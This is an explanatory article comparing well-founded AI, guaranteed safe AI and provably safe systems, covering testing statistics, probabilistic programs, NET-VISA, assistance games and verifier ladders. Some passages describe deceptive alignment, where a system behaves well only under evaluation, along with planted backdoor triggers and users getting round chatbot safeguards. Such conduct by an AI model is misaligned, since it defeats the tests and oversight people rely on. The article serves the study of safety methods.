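# Well-founded AI, guaranteed safe AI and provably safe systems compared

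## Why testing falls short and what the three proposals offer instead

Well-founded AI, guaranteed safe AI and provably safe systems are three related proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence safe using explicit models and mathematical guarantees. Well-founded AI is an idea from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose lecture slides *Safe AI* propose building the AI itself from components with rigorous meaning. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes checking an AI system, whatever its internal workings, against a mathematical description of the world and a formal statement of what counts as safe. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that software and hardware run only with a machine-checked proof that they meet their specification.

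Developers today judge an AI system mainly by trying it out on many cases and by red-teaming, which means paying people to make it misbehave. Both methods find real faults, but proponents of all three proposals argue that neither can give the confidence regulators already demand for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They expect future AI to be at least as dangerous as those. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate subcommittee that his research concerns how people can permanently keep power over machines that become more powerful than they are. Simple statistics show why a good test score is weak evidence for a claim of that kind.

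### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a driverless car covers a million miles without a failure, and treat each mile as an independent trial with the same unknown chance p of failure. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. A million miles without a failure therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the car fails at most about three times per million miles. A manufacturer who wants to claim at most one failure per million miles needs about three million miles without a failure.

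Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that a side effect's absence from the trial does not show that the drug never causes it. Dalrymple and colleagues also use the example of the million-mile car, and conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million. That is a looser standard than 95% confidence, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still complete a million miles without failure about 37% of the time.

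The amount of testing required becomes impractical when the failure in question is a death. Kalra and Paddock's RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, uses the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. If one death occurs during the test, the requirement rises to roughly 435 million miles under the report's more general formula. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20%, rather than just bounding it, would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

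Testing works much better for common failures. Reported injuries ran at 77 per 100 million miles, and about four million miles without an injury would be enough to demonstrate a matching rate. Testing falls short for failures that are both rare and severe, which are the source of most worries about advanced AI.

### When the bound lapses

Even these modest bounds hold only if future use resembles the test. Test miles driven on dry suburban roads establish no bound for driving in snow. In a subtler example from Dalrymple and colleagues, human drivers get used to driverless cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them, so the cars' presence helps change the conditions on the road. The researchers expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations simply by being in use, so they advise developers to assume from the outset that conditions will shift. They add that a developer who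 relies on rigorous testing would presumably have to repeat it for each new system.

Deliberate attacks also break the assumption, because the 3/n bound applies to trials drawn at random from ordinary use, while an attacker searches for an input that fails. Russell shows road signs that researchers altered so that an image classifier misread them. Someone who trains a model can also plant a backdoor, which causes bad behaviour when a hidden trigger is present, and can make it cryptographically hard for anyone who does not know the trigger to find. Testing also misses simpler failures. Testers evaluated the chatbot ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release.

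The hardest case for testing is a system that can tell when it is being tested. Imagine a program with two branches, one that runs when the input looks like an evaluation and one that runs otherwise. A million clean trials bound the failure rate of the first branch to three in a million, but the second branch has never run, and more tests of the same kind won't change that. Researchers call it deceptive alignment when a system behaves well in evaluations in order to subvert them. Dalrymple and colleagues claim only that testing has difficulty ruling this out. That seems right, since a tester who could make the evaluation indistinguishable from real use would see the same behavior in both, but doing so for every situation a general-purpose system might later face would be much harder.

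Engineers have long overcome the limits of testing by reasoning about how a machine's parts work together. For example, a car might have two sensors, either of which is enough to detect a pedestrian, and each of which misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian at most once in 100 million. About 30,000 trials of each sensor without a miss support the first figure, but testing the pair directly would take about 300 million to support the second. The saving in trials depends entirely on the assumption of independence, which someone has to state and defend because it may be false, as when heavy rain blinds both sensors at once.

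Dalrymple and colleagues think this is how other fields became safe. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is loose, since materials and inspection presumably improved too, but it illustrates what they want for AI, which is an explicit theory that outsiders can challenge and from which a failure rate can be derived.

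### The basic terms, using a lift

In a passenger lift, the policy is the rule the controller uses to turn observations, such as button presses and the car's position, into actions, such as starting the motor or opening the doors. A world model is an explicit mathematical description of how those actions change the world, with its uncertainty. For the lift, it might include how far the car travels after the brake closes, with anywhere from zero to eight people aboard.

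A safety specification is a formal statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable, for instance that a lift car never moves while a door is open. The controller only issues commands, and whether the car moves depends on the motor, the cable and the brake. Without a world model that includes those parts, an engineer can prove facts about the commands but not that the car will meet the specification.

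A verifier is a procedure that establishes whether, or how probably, a system meets a specification relative to a world model. For a simple enough lift, it could check every combination of floor, door position and button. Some verifiers also produce a proof certificate, which is evidence for a claim. A small, trusted program can check this evidence, so nobody needs to trust whoever produced it. Checking a proof is easy even though finding one may be extremely hard, and Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of a checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. The building's owner could then accept a lift from a manufacturer she distrusts, with software she cannot understand, provided she trusts the checker, the specification and the model.

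The last two terms matter most for Russell's proposal. Semantics is a precise account of what each expression or component of a system means. A variable called "door closed" in the controller might mean that the latch has engaged, or only that the door motor has finished turning, and a proof that confuses the two can't guarantee that the door is latched. A probabilistic program makes random choices and so defines a probability model, which can be used to draw conclusions from data. For the lift, a short program could choose the number of passengers and the wear on the brake at random, then compute the stopping distance. An inference algorithm can then use a month of measured stops to infer how worn the brake probably is.

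### The three proposals and their authors

Russell's well-founded AI applies these ideas to the AI system's internals. Russell argues that black-box AI is unlikely to support the assurance and transparency that people require of it. The title of a London Futurists podcast interview with him, *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*, summarizes his attitude fairly well. His alternative starts from a formal language with a rigorous semantics, such as a probabilistic programming language, and derives the properties of the whole agent from those of its components and how they fit together. The agent runs on verified software within a "secure digital ecosystem" in which hardware will not run uncertified programs. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Russell received a fellowship in 2022 to work on the idea with his Berkeley colleagues Sanjit Seshia and Alvin Cheung,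 on the hypothesis that general-purpose AI has to know things and reason with that knowledge.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research published their proposal in September 2023. It centres on proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy given specifications. Chips would check the proof and run only software with a valid one, and the same requirement would apply to drones and DNA synthesis machines. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument relies on the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. A proof is therefore useful even if it comes from an AI that nobody trusts, as long as the specification is right and the hardware that checks the proof is sound.

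In the 2024 guaranteed safe AI paper, David Dalrymple and colleagues define a family of designs in which a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together yield a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee may be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm, and the AI can be a neural network that no one understands. Dalrymple, also known as "davidad", worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder that built a research programme on the idea and described it in *Safeguarded AI* (2024).

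The three proposals come from overlapping groups of researchers. Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and Seshia are all core authors of the 2024 paper, as is Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who has his own agenda for a cautious "scientist" AI. According to the acknowledgements, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple discovered how similar their agendas were at the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and this was a key cause of the paper. Dalrymple and Joar Skalse of Oxford University then led the drafting. The paper lists Russell's 2022 work and Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 work among the central examples of guaranteed safe AI.

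Before the summit, Tegmark and Omohundro had already cited Russell for the case that proof-carrying code can advance AI safety, and his certified ecosystem is close to their scheme for hardware. The collaboration continued in March 2025, when all five core authors named above and Dalrymple presented at the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit in San Francisco. Russell, Tegmark and Bengio later sat on the planning committee of the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety with a section on verification.

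### Understanding the AI or checking its effects

The designs still differ on whether people must understand the AI itself or can just check its effects on the world. Russell wants people to understand it, since his agent's properties are supposed to follow from the meaning of its parts. In Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme, people need to be able to read the world model, but the guarantee holds even if the AI remains opaque. Tegmark and Omohundro take a position in between. They would accept an opaque system's proof that an action it recommends is safe, but they expect the powerful programs that people finally deploy to be ordinary verifiable code, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify.

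The choice depends largely on whether the world model or the policy is simpler. Dalrymple and colleagues draw an analogy with chess, whose rules are much less complex than a policy that plays it well, so a readable model of the game is easier to build than a readable policy. The analogy somewhat overstates their case, because the rules of chess are complete and agreed on, while no such rules exist for how pedestrians or markets behave. They accept that a readable policy may be easier to build in some domains, and think experiments should settle the question for each domain.

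## Well-founded AI: building the agent from parts whose meaning is known

In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, Russell explained that an AI system is well-founded if people can rigorously understand how it works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. A lift controller easily meets this definition, and Russell wants general-purpose AI to meet it too. He hopes that demonstrating a powerful and safe system of this kind would draw effort away from the "completely mysterious" systems that large technology companies are building.

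Russell told the Senate subcommittee that for most of the field's history, AI researchers broke intelligence down into parts, worked out the mathematics of each part and combined the parts into a system. They could usually predict whether a change to the design would help. Deep learning has since displaced that method in much of the field. Engineers now train a neural network, a circuit with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, by making quintillions of small adjustments that improve its performance on vast data sets. The finished network may perform very well, but nobody can state the principles on which it works.

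Russell would still use neural networks as components. His example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the human world champion at Go. AlphaGo explores a tree of possible future moves, as game programs have done for decades, and uses neural networks to choose which branches to explore and to judge how good a position is. An engineer can therefore state what each network's output is supposed to mean, even though she can't explain how the network produces it. The output can still be wrong. Russell's group found an unusual but legal style of play that let an average human player beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human.

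### The four features and the Berkeley project

The four features of well-founded AI on Russell's 2023 slides are a formal language with rigorous semantics, agent properties derived from components, verified software and a secure ecosystem of certified hardware. The language has to be "decomposable", meaning that the meaning of an expression follows from the meanings of its parts. As an example of deriving an agent's properties from its components, suppose designers have shown that a perception module misreads the situation at most 1% of the time, and that a planner given a correct reading picks a bad action at most 1% of the time. The agent then picks a bad action at most 2% of the time, whatever is inside the two modules. Real agents need harder theorems, because each action affects what the agent perceives next and small errors can build up over thousands of steps.

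The agent also needs verified software, because a derivation about its behaviour holds only if the compiler and the inference code implement the semantics correctly.

Russell's fellowship project with Seshia and Cheung covers roughly the first three features. Schmidt Sciences' page *Stuart Russell* describes it as an "alternative bet" to deep learning that combines expressive probabilistic languages, a theory of agents made from components, and formal verification. The motivating example is LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves. An AI system that invented LIGO would have to know physics, and it could not have learned that physics from earlier LIGOs, because there were none. Five papers from 2023 and 2024 appear under the project, including one on sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods for approximate inference, one on generating programs, and one that looks for evidence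 that a chess-playing neural network plans ahead. These are useful pieces, but none of the five titles mentions a general-purpose agent.

Russell has acknowledged that the work is at an early stage. He told the senators that well-founded AI was one of four lines of research on systems that are safe by design. Another aims at systems that learn human preferences. A third would confine an AI to provably sound reasoning, so that it cannot deceive or give incorrect answers. The fourth is the general study of formally correct software, which Russell said overlaps only slightly with AI research. He thinks that overlap must grow considerably before anyone can formally guarantee safety.

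Five months later, Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, argued that developers should have to demonstrate safety to regulators before they release a system. He conceded that "safe" is too vague a requirement for now, and suggested starting with proofs that a system will not copy itself, break into other computers, divulge classified information or defame real people. Proving the last property would require a formal definition of defamation, even for a fully readable agent.

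### A three-line probabilistic program

Consider two stations that listen for underground explosions. In any given hour, an event occurs with probability 0.01. Each station fires with probability 0.9 if there is an event, and with probability 0.05 if there is none. A probabilistic program for this needs three lines:

```
event     ~ Bernoulli(0.01)
station_A ~ Bernoulli(0.9 if event else 0.05)
station_B ~ Bernoulli(0.9 if event else 0.05)
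```

Each line makes a random yes-or-no choice with the stated probability. An inference algorithm draws conclusions by comparing the ways the program could have produced what the stations recorded. The probability that an event occurs and both stations detect it is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081. The probability that no event occurs and both stations give false alarms is 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0025. If both stations fired, the probability that an event occurred is therefore 0.0081 / (0.0081 + 0.0025), or about 0.77. If exactly one fired, the probability is only about 0.02, because a false alarm at one station is much more common than an event that the other station missed.

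Now suppose station B ages and fires in only half of the hours with an event. An engineer changes the 0.9 in the third line to 0.5 and leaves everything else alone. Every conclusion that depends on station B then changes accordingly.

| What the stations recorded | Probability of an event, both stations healthy | Probability of an event, station B degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Both fired | 0.77 | 0.65 |
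| Only A fired | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Only B fired | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Neither fired | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |

In the second row, where only A fires, the program now assigns an event more than four times the probability it did before, because B's silence has become weaker evidence. Nobody had to write a rule for that case. A neural network trained on old records from the two stations might have no single number that represents station B's sensitivity, so the engineer would probably have to gather new records and retrain the network.

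This kind of inspection leaves much unproved. For example, the program treats false alarms at the two stations as independent. If a storm sets off both stations in one hour out of a hundred, the probability of an event when both fire is only about 0.40. A proof that the original program correctly computes 0.77 would still be valid, but anyone who relied on that figure would be badly overconfident. A seismologist who reads the program can raise the specific objection that it leaves out storms, but only if she notices the omission.

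Real monitoring also requires a program that can handle an unknown number of objects. Russell gives an example from computer security, in which a dishonest person opens many accounts that recommend one another. His program first draws the number of people, typically around a thousand, and decides at random which of them are honest. An honest person gets one login, and a dishonest person typically gets about a hundred. The program also specifies how often logins deal with and recommend each other. If two logins have done business and belong to the same owner, the chance of a recommendation is 99%. Given a record of transactions, an inference algorithm can then infer who probably owns which logins, even when the number of people is unknown.

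### NET-VISA and the search for nuclear tests

The most developed system that Russell cites for this approach is NET-VISA, which helps monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty has not entered into force, but the organization preparing for it, the CTBTO in Vienna, already runs a worldwide network of sensors. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of a planned 321 stations were certified at the end of 2025. Most of them record vibrations in the ground, the sea or the air. Software turns the recordings into detections, each with a time, a direction and a strength. Other software then has to work out which detections at different stations came from the same event, when many events happen every day and many detections are noise.

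A program called Global Association has done this job since 2001. It divides the Earth's surface into cells and looks for combinations of detections that an event in each cell could have caused. It then resolves the overlaps using rules with many parameters that are hard to tune by hand.

NET-VISA works more like the station program on a much larger scale. Its model specifies how likely an event is at each place, how strong a signal should be at a given distance, how likely each station is to detect it, and how large the errors in time and direction tend to be. It also allows for false detections and for the vibrations that follow an earlier signal. The software learns most of the seismic probabilities from the last 60 days of events reviewed by human analysts, and updates them every week.

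NET-VISA treats each detection as the possible first sign of an event and proposes events that would explain it. It then reassigns detections among the proposed events and adjusts each event's place, time and size to improve the fit. It scores each event by comparing the probability of the data if the event happened with the probability if it did not and its detections were noise or trailing vibrations. It drops an event if noise or trailing vibrations explain the data better.

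NET-VISA assigns every place on Earth some probability of an event, so that a model trained mostly on earthquakes won't overlook an explosion where earthquakes never happen. In a test on data from 2013, the North Korean nuclear test of that February received an event score of 821.5, while the score for its location was −12.7. The evidence from the detections far outweighed the unlikely location, though the margin would have been smaller for a weaker explosion.

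NET-VISA did clearly better than its predecessor, Global Association, in regular operation. Between July 2018 and July 2019, its automatic list contained 86% of the events in the bulletin that analysts finally approved, compared with 70% for Global Association, so it missed less than half as many. About 53% of the events on NET-VISA's list did not appear in the approved bulletin, compared with 56% for Global Association, although some of these were real events too small to qualify.

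The approved bulletin is an imperfect reference because analysts compiled it from Global Association's list first and then looked at NET-VISA's additional events. A more independent check used events from 2013 that other seismologists had located to within 5 kilometres. Ninety-three of these events appeared in all three lists: Global Association's, NET-VISA's and the analysts'. Another 93 appeared only in NET-VISA's list, and 8 appeared only in the analysts' list.

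In January 2018, analysts began routinely using NET-VISA to find additional events to review after finishing Global Association's list. Over the next 1,200 days, their own list contained 4.6% more events than over the previous 1,200 days, an increase of about seven a day. Such lists matter because they are the data centre's first products that would indicate a suspicious explosion, according to *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (2023). By September 2025, the centre was adding NET-VISA's events to its standard lists, as Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, including Russell, report in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (2025). They are also working on learning the model's probabilities from five to ten years of data, which they hope will make the results more consistent.

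A successor called SIGVISA skips the detection step and models the raw signals. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that SIGVISA found many additional small events without losing precision and cut the average location error by a factor of four compared with existing systems.

The history of NET-VISA also shows that a readable model can need years of work before it is a finished tool. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, recalls that it began as a probabilistic program that took only a few minutes to write. Developing it, testing it and extending it to sound in water and air then took about seven years. Readability did help with at least one fault. Evaluators found that NET-VISA did slightly worse on events deeper than 300 kilometres, and they could identify a likely cause in its assumptions about depth, though they had few such events to study.

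This is good evidence that explicit probabilistic models can outperform an older engineered system on a hard practical problem, but it is weaker evidence about AI in general. Seismologists already knew how waves travel through the Earth. The older system, Global Association, was not a deep neural network, so the comparison does not show that well-founded AI is better than deep learning. NET-VISA has no proven bound on how many events it will miss, and people check its output. It also takes no actions and has no goals.

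### Assistance games and the off-switch

An agent needs some account of what to aim for, which is the part of Russell's definition about what a system "wants". Most AI researchers follow what he calls the standard model, in which people fix an objective and the machine pursues it. Russell considers this a mistake, because people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly, and a more capable machine will pursue a faulty objective more effectively. He suspects that social media already provides an example. An algorithm rewarded for clicks can do well by showing people what they like, but also by gradually making them more predictable.

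His alternative is the assistance game. In the simplest version, a human and a robot receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's preferences, but only the human knows them. The robot starts with a probability for each set of preferences the human might have, and updates those probabilities by watching what the human chooses, requests or forbids. Because the human knows that the robot is learning, she may also act to teach it. A well-founded agent could represent her preferences as another random variable in its program, so an engineer could inspect its current beliefs about them.

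In an assistance game, a robot whose only objective is to help its owner can do better by letting her decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot is considering an act that is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and being switched off is worth 0. If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it proposes the act and lets her decide, she allows it when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −10. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

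The same reasoning works for other numbers. If U is the unknown value of the act, deferring yields the average of max(U, 0), because the owner blocks the act whenever U is negative. Deciding alone yields at best the larger of 0 and the average of U. Deferring is therefore never worse on average, but the robot gains nothing by leaving the switch alone if it is already certain whether the act is good or bad.

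The result depends on strong assumptions about the owner. She must know whether the act is good for her, choose accordingly, and be able to reach the switch in time. Asking her must also do little harm. In the example, the robot would do better to act at once if the delay reduced the value of the outcome by more than 4.

Human error matters even more. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which falls below 2 once e exceeds 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the act is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, it does better to defer only if e is less than 1 − p. A robot that is 99% sure will therefore defer only to a person who errs less than 1% of the time. That is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified, but people worry about a robot that is confident and wrong.

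The robot's starting probabilities therefore matter a great deal. If they assign zero probability to the human's actual preferences, no amount of watching her will correct the mistake. This is why Russell places conditions on these probabilities in the theorem that such a robot never leaves its owner worse off on average.

Learning preferences from behaviour is difficult because people often act against their own interests. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational might watch someone lose at chess and conclude that she wanted to lose. Her preferences may also change over time, and a machine could make its job easier by nudging them towards ones it can satisfy. When a machine's actions affect many people, someone has to decide how to weigh their interests against each other. Russell told the senators that the technology was far from ready to be a template that regulators could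 require.

### The 2022 forecast

In 2022 Russell predicted that AI would probably move back, within a decade, from end-to-end deep learning towards modular systems with well-defined meanings. In end-to-end learning, engineers train one network to do the whole job, from raw input to output. Russell expected deep learning to keep an important role in connecting the new systems to raw sensory data, and he cited Waymo's self-driving cars as a project that already worked this way. He said his view was far from universal.

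He gave six reasons:

- Deep learning generalises poorly in some situations and needs far more data than people do.
- Such problems might contribute to the failure of prominent projects such as self-driving cars.
- Engineers can analyse a system more rigorously if they can describe it as having knowledge and reasoning with it.
- Circuits, including neural networks, are a limited way of expressing general knowledge.
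- A system needs prior knowledge to generalise reliably from a few examples.
- It would be very useful to improve a system by telling it something, without having to supply more training data.

As of October 2026, the forecast swing has not happened, and the field has mostly moved in the opposite direction. The most capable general-purpose systems are still large neural networks, which have improved greatly since Russell wrote. The forecast period has several years left.

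Some of the reasons have held up better than others. Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, so self-driving cars have not failed as a class. This partly supports Russell, who had named Waymo as a modular project, but it also removes one of the pressures he expected to drive researchers away from deep learning. The argument about rigour is as strong as it was in 2022, but developers have found that customers will buy systems built without rigour.

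Language models have weakened the last two reasons. Training on a very large amount of text seems to give a network a good deal of prior knowledge, and a user can now tell it new facts by typing them in. This provides much of the convenience Russell wanted but not the rigour, because a sentence in a prompt has no precise effect on the system's behaviour that anyone could use in a proof.

The argument about circuits has held up only in part. In 2023 Russell pointed out that language models passed their input through a fixed number of layers and so could not deliberate for long before answering, that they had no memory beyond the text in front of them, and that they still could not reliably add long numbers. Developers have since worked around much of this by training models to write out long chains of reasoning and by letting them run programs and keep notes. Russell had warned that many groups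 were looking for such workarounds, and he advised against complacency. Using separate programs for exact calculation is arguably a small step towards the modular systems he predicted, although the part that decides what to calculate is still opaque.

### The cost of inference and the success of scaling

Exact inference quickly takes too much computation as variables are added. The station program has three yes-or-no variables, so a computer can add up the probabilities of all eight combinations. Each further variable doubles the number, and 300 of them would give about 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. NET-VISA may use hundreds of thousands of variables. Its inference is still feasible because most of them have little to do with one another, and because it looks for a good explanation of the data without proving that there is no better one. Shashkin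 and colleagues describe its inference as heuristic. Such approximation is a serious problem for a proposal built around guarantees, since a theorem about exact probabilities does not automatically apply to an agent that acts on approximate ones. Russell's reply that machines can learn well-defined representations helps somewhat, because a system might learn simpler models or learn where to search for good explanations, but someone would still have to bound the remaining error.

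The success of scaling is probably the harder objection. Developers have obtained broad abilities by training larger networks on more data, and no modular system has come close to the same range. Russell believed in 2023 that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce human-level general AI, though he allowed that language models were probably part of the solution. He answers the suggestion that modular systems are too rigid to compete by saying that people need not build the representations by hand. Science, he points out, is a modular body of knowledge with well-defined meanings, and people ultimately learned it from data. This shows that such learning is possible, but the learning took many scientists several centuries. NET-VISA learns the numbers in its model, but people supplied the structure, including the idea that there are events, stations and waves. For well-founded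 AI to compete in general, machines would have to learn the structure too, in a form that people can read. The language models that Russell distrusts may help, since they can already write small explicit models of the world.

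## Guaranteed safe AI: checking a system against a world model

In Dalrymple and colleagues' approach, the guarantee comes from components around the AI, so the AI itself can be a large neural network, a hand-written program or Russell's modular agent. The verifier can check the whole system or just one of its outputs.

The best argument for this arrangement is that someone has to write a model of the world whichever AI is used, and a verifier can then check the AI's behaviour against that model without anyone having to understand the AI as well. The model is necessary because harm happens outside the computer. As in the lift example, a proof about outputs alone cannot establish physical safety, so ARIA's programme thesis requires a model of whatever the AI affects, such as motors, patients or power lines.

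The arrangement is also better suited to rapid progress in AI. A guarantee derived from the parts of one agent no longer applies when a developer replaces that agent, but a model of the power grid and a definition of safe voltage remain useful. Rivals who distrust each other could also use the same model. Dalrymple and colleagues point to nuclear treaties, which states ratified partly because each could verify that the others were not diverting nuclear work to military use. A government could similarly check another country's certificate against a specification both governments had read.

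In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, two of the paper's co-authors, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, describe the kind of guarantee they mean. Ammann's example is an engineer's statement that a bridge has less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing in ten years, as long as it carries no more than about three tons. Goldhaber expects similar statements about AI in one specific area at a time, such as power infrastructure.

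### The formal definition

The paper's appendix defines a guaranteed safe AI system using the following notation. S is the set of possible states of the world, A is the set of actions the AI can take, and O is the set of observations it can make. Π is the set of all policies, and M is the set of all world models. The symbol Δ means "all probability distributions over", and 𝒫 means "all subsets of".

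| Object | Formal type | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, π | from past observations and actions to a choice of action | What the AI does, given everything it has seen and done |
| World model, m | S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S)) | For each state and action, a set of probability distributions over what the AI observes and which state comes next |
| Safety specification, ψ | Π × M → [0, 1] | A score between 0 and 1 for a policy in a world model |
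| Verifier, V | Π × M → 𝒫([0, 1]) | A procedure that computes or estimates that score, and may return a range |

A guaranteed safe AI system is the combination ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, where the verifier's output V(π, m) lies in a set of permissible values. The policy π is defined only as a rule from histories to actions, so the definition doesn't depend on how a developer produced it.

The world model returns a set of distributions because modellers often don't know the right probabilities. Suppose a driverless car passes a parked van that hides the pavement. Local records suggest that a pedestrian steps out in between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 passes, and nobody can narrow the range. The set then contains one distribution for each rate in that range. If the modellers knew the rate, the set would contain a single distribution, which the definition also allows.

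Let the specification's score be the highest probability of a collision under any distribution in the set, and let the permissible values run from 0 to 0.0001. At 30 miles per hour, the car fails to stop for 5% of the pedestrians who step out. Its score is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so it is not safe enough. At 20 miles per hour, it fails to stop for 0.1% of them. The score is then 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, which is well within the limit.

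A verifier often can't compute the score exactly and can only find a range that contains it. If that range is 0 to 0.00003 for the slower policy, the policy passes, because the whole range is permissible. If the range is 0 to 0.0002, the verifier has to reject the policy even though it is safe. Imprecise verification therefore reduces performance, even when it doesn't compromise safety.

These four types do not require the world model to be true. Dalrymple and colleagues' less formal definition adds that requirement, at least in part. Under this definition, the model should cover every future effect of the AI that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of what might happen. The definition also requires the specification to express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. Developers may use several world models, or a probability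 distribution over models as in Bengio's variant.

### The three ladders

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked, not by how easy they are to build. Each component has its own scale, so the same number means different things for different components.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
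| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few manageable properties | Random tests generated from templates |
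| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logical rules that rely on neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI composes from human-audited parts | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
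| 7 | | A complete account of everything people might want | The same sampling, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The top level of the world-model ladder, like the bottom, has no world model. It suits properties that don't depend on the outside world, such as whether a sorting program on a working computer returns its list in order. Most properties that matter for physical safety do depend on the outside world.

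The definition excludes systems at the bottom of the specification or verifier ladder, because they have no specification or no quantitative guarantee. A system with no world model qualifies only if its specification holds in every possible world. Verifier levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, and even the most sophisticated can't show how likely the remaining failures are. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees require level 8, 9 or 10. Their definition is somewhat more lenient because it also accepts a guarantee that holds only in the limit of unlimited computation. In its August 2024 revision, ARIA counted level 7 as a qualifying method.

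The boundary is less clear on the other two ladders. A black-box simulator could have the right formal type for a world model, but experts couldn't audit it, and the guarantee would be only as good as their trust in it. Human intuitions and natural-language instructions are not formal statements, so specifications seem to qualify from about level 3. Level 4 is a mixed case, because a rule might state precisely that no person may be injured but use a neural network to define "person".

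A single system can use different levels for different parts of the world. Engineers might prove properties of a sensor that hold in any environment, and use a much weaker model for the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people with a nondeterministic model, which lists the ways they might behave without assigning probabilities. The verifier must show that the AI is safe for every behaviour on the list. The model stays readable, but a long list may leave the AI with very few actions it can take.

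### Sound bounds and asymptotic estimates

A sound upper bound is a number that the probability of failure, according to the world model, cannot exceed. An asymptotic estimate approaches that probability with more computation, but may be far off when the computation stops.

Suppose a delivery vehicle always crashes in one combination of ice, darkness and a blocked lane. In the world model, this combination occurs on one trip in 10,000. A level 6 verifier draws trips at random from the model and counts the crashes. After 1,000 simulated trips, there is a 90% chance that it has counted none and estimates the crash rate as zero. The estimate would eventually converge to 0.0001, but the guarantee doesn't specify when to stop sampling. A level 7 verifier searches for failures first and would probably find the crash sooner.

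At level 8, the verifier can quantify how much it might have missed. If the simulated trips are independent, the 3/n rule applies, and 1,000 trips without a crash support a crash rate below about 0.003 per trip with 95% confidence. Unlike test miles, simulated trips cost little, and the world model explicitly specifies the conditions they come from.

A level 9 verifier's result need not depend on luck. The verifier could divide all possible trips into regions, such as daytime trips on dry roads, and try to prove each region safe. It would count every trip outside the proven regions as a crash, so if those regions account for 99.95% of the model's probability, it would report a bound of 0.0005 on the probability of a crash. Splitting the remaining regions further would lower the bound towards 0.0001, but never below it.

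ARIA's original thesis required sound bounds. The August revision also allowed asymptotic estimates, provided the method includes an adversarial search for failures. This made the programme more feasible but weakened its possible guarantees. A certificate for such an estimate could be a record of the random sampling. A checker would confirm that each step was valid and that the random numbers came from a public source, presumably so that an AI could not pick numbers that miss its failures.

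### The gatekeeper in ARIA's original design

ARIA's thesis, first published in February 2024, combined the three components into a workflow called a gatekeeper, which lets an AI act only after the AI has passed verification. In ARIA's design, people use powerful general-purpose AI to build the gatekeeper.

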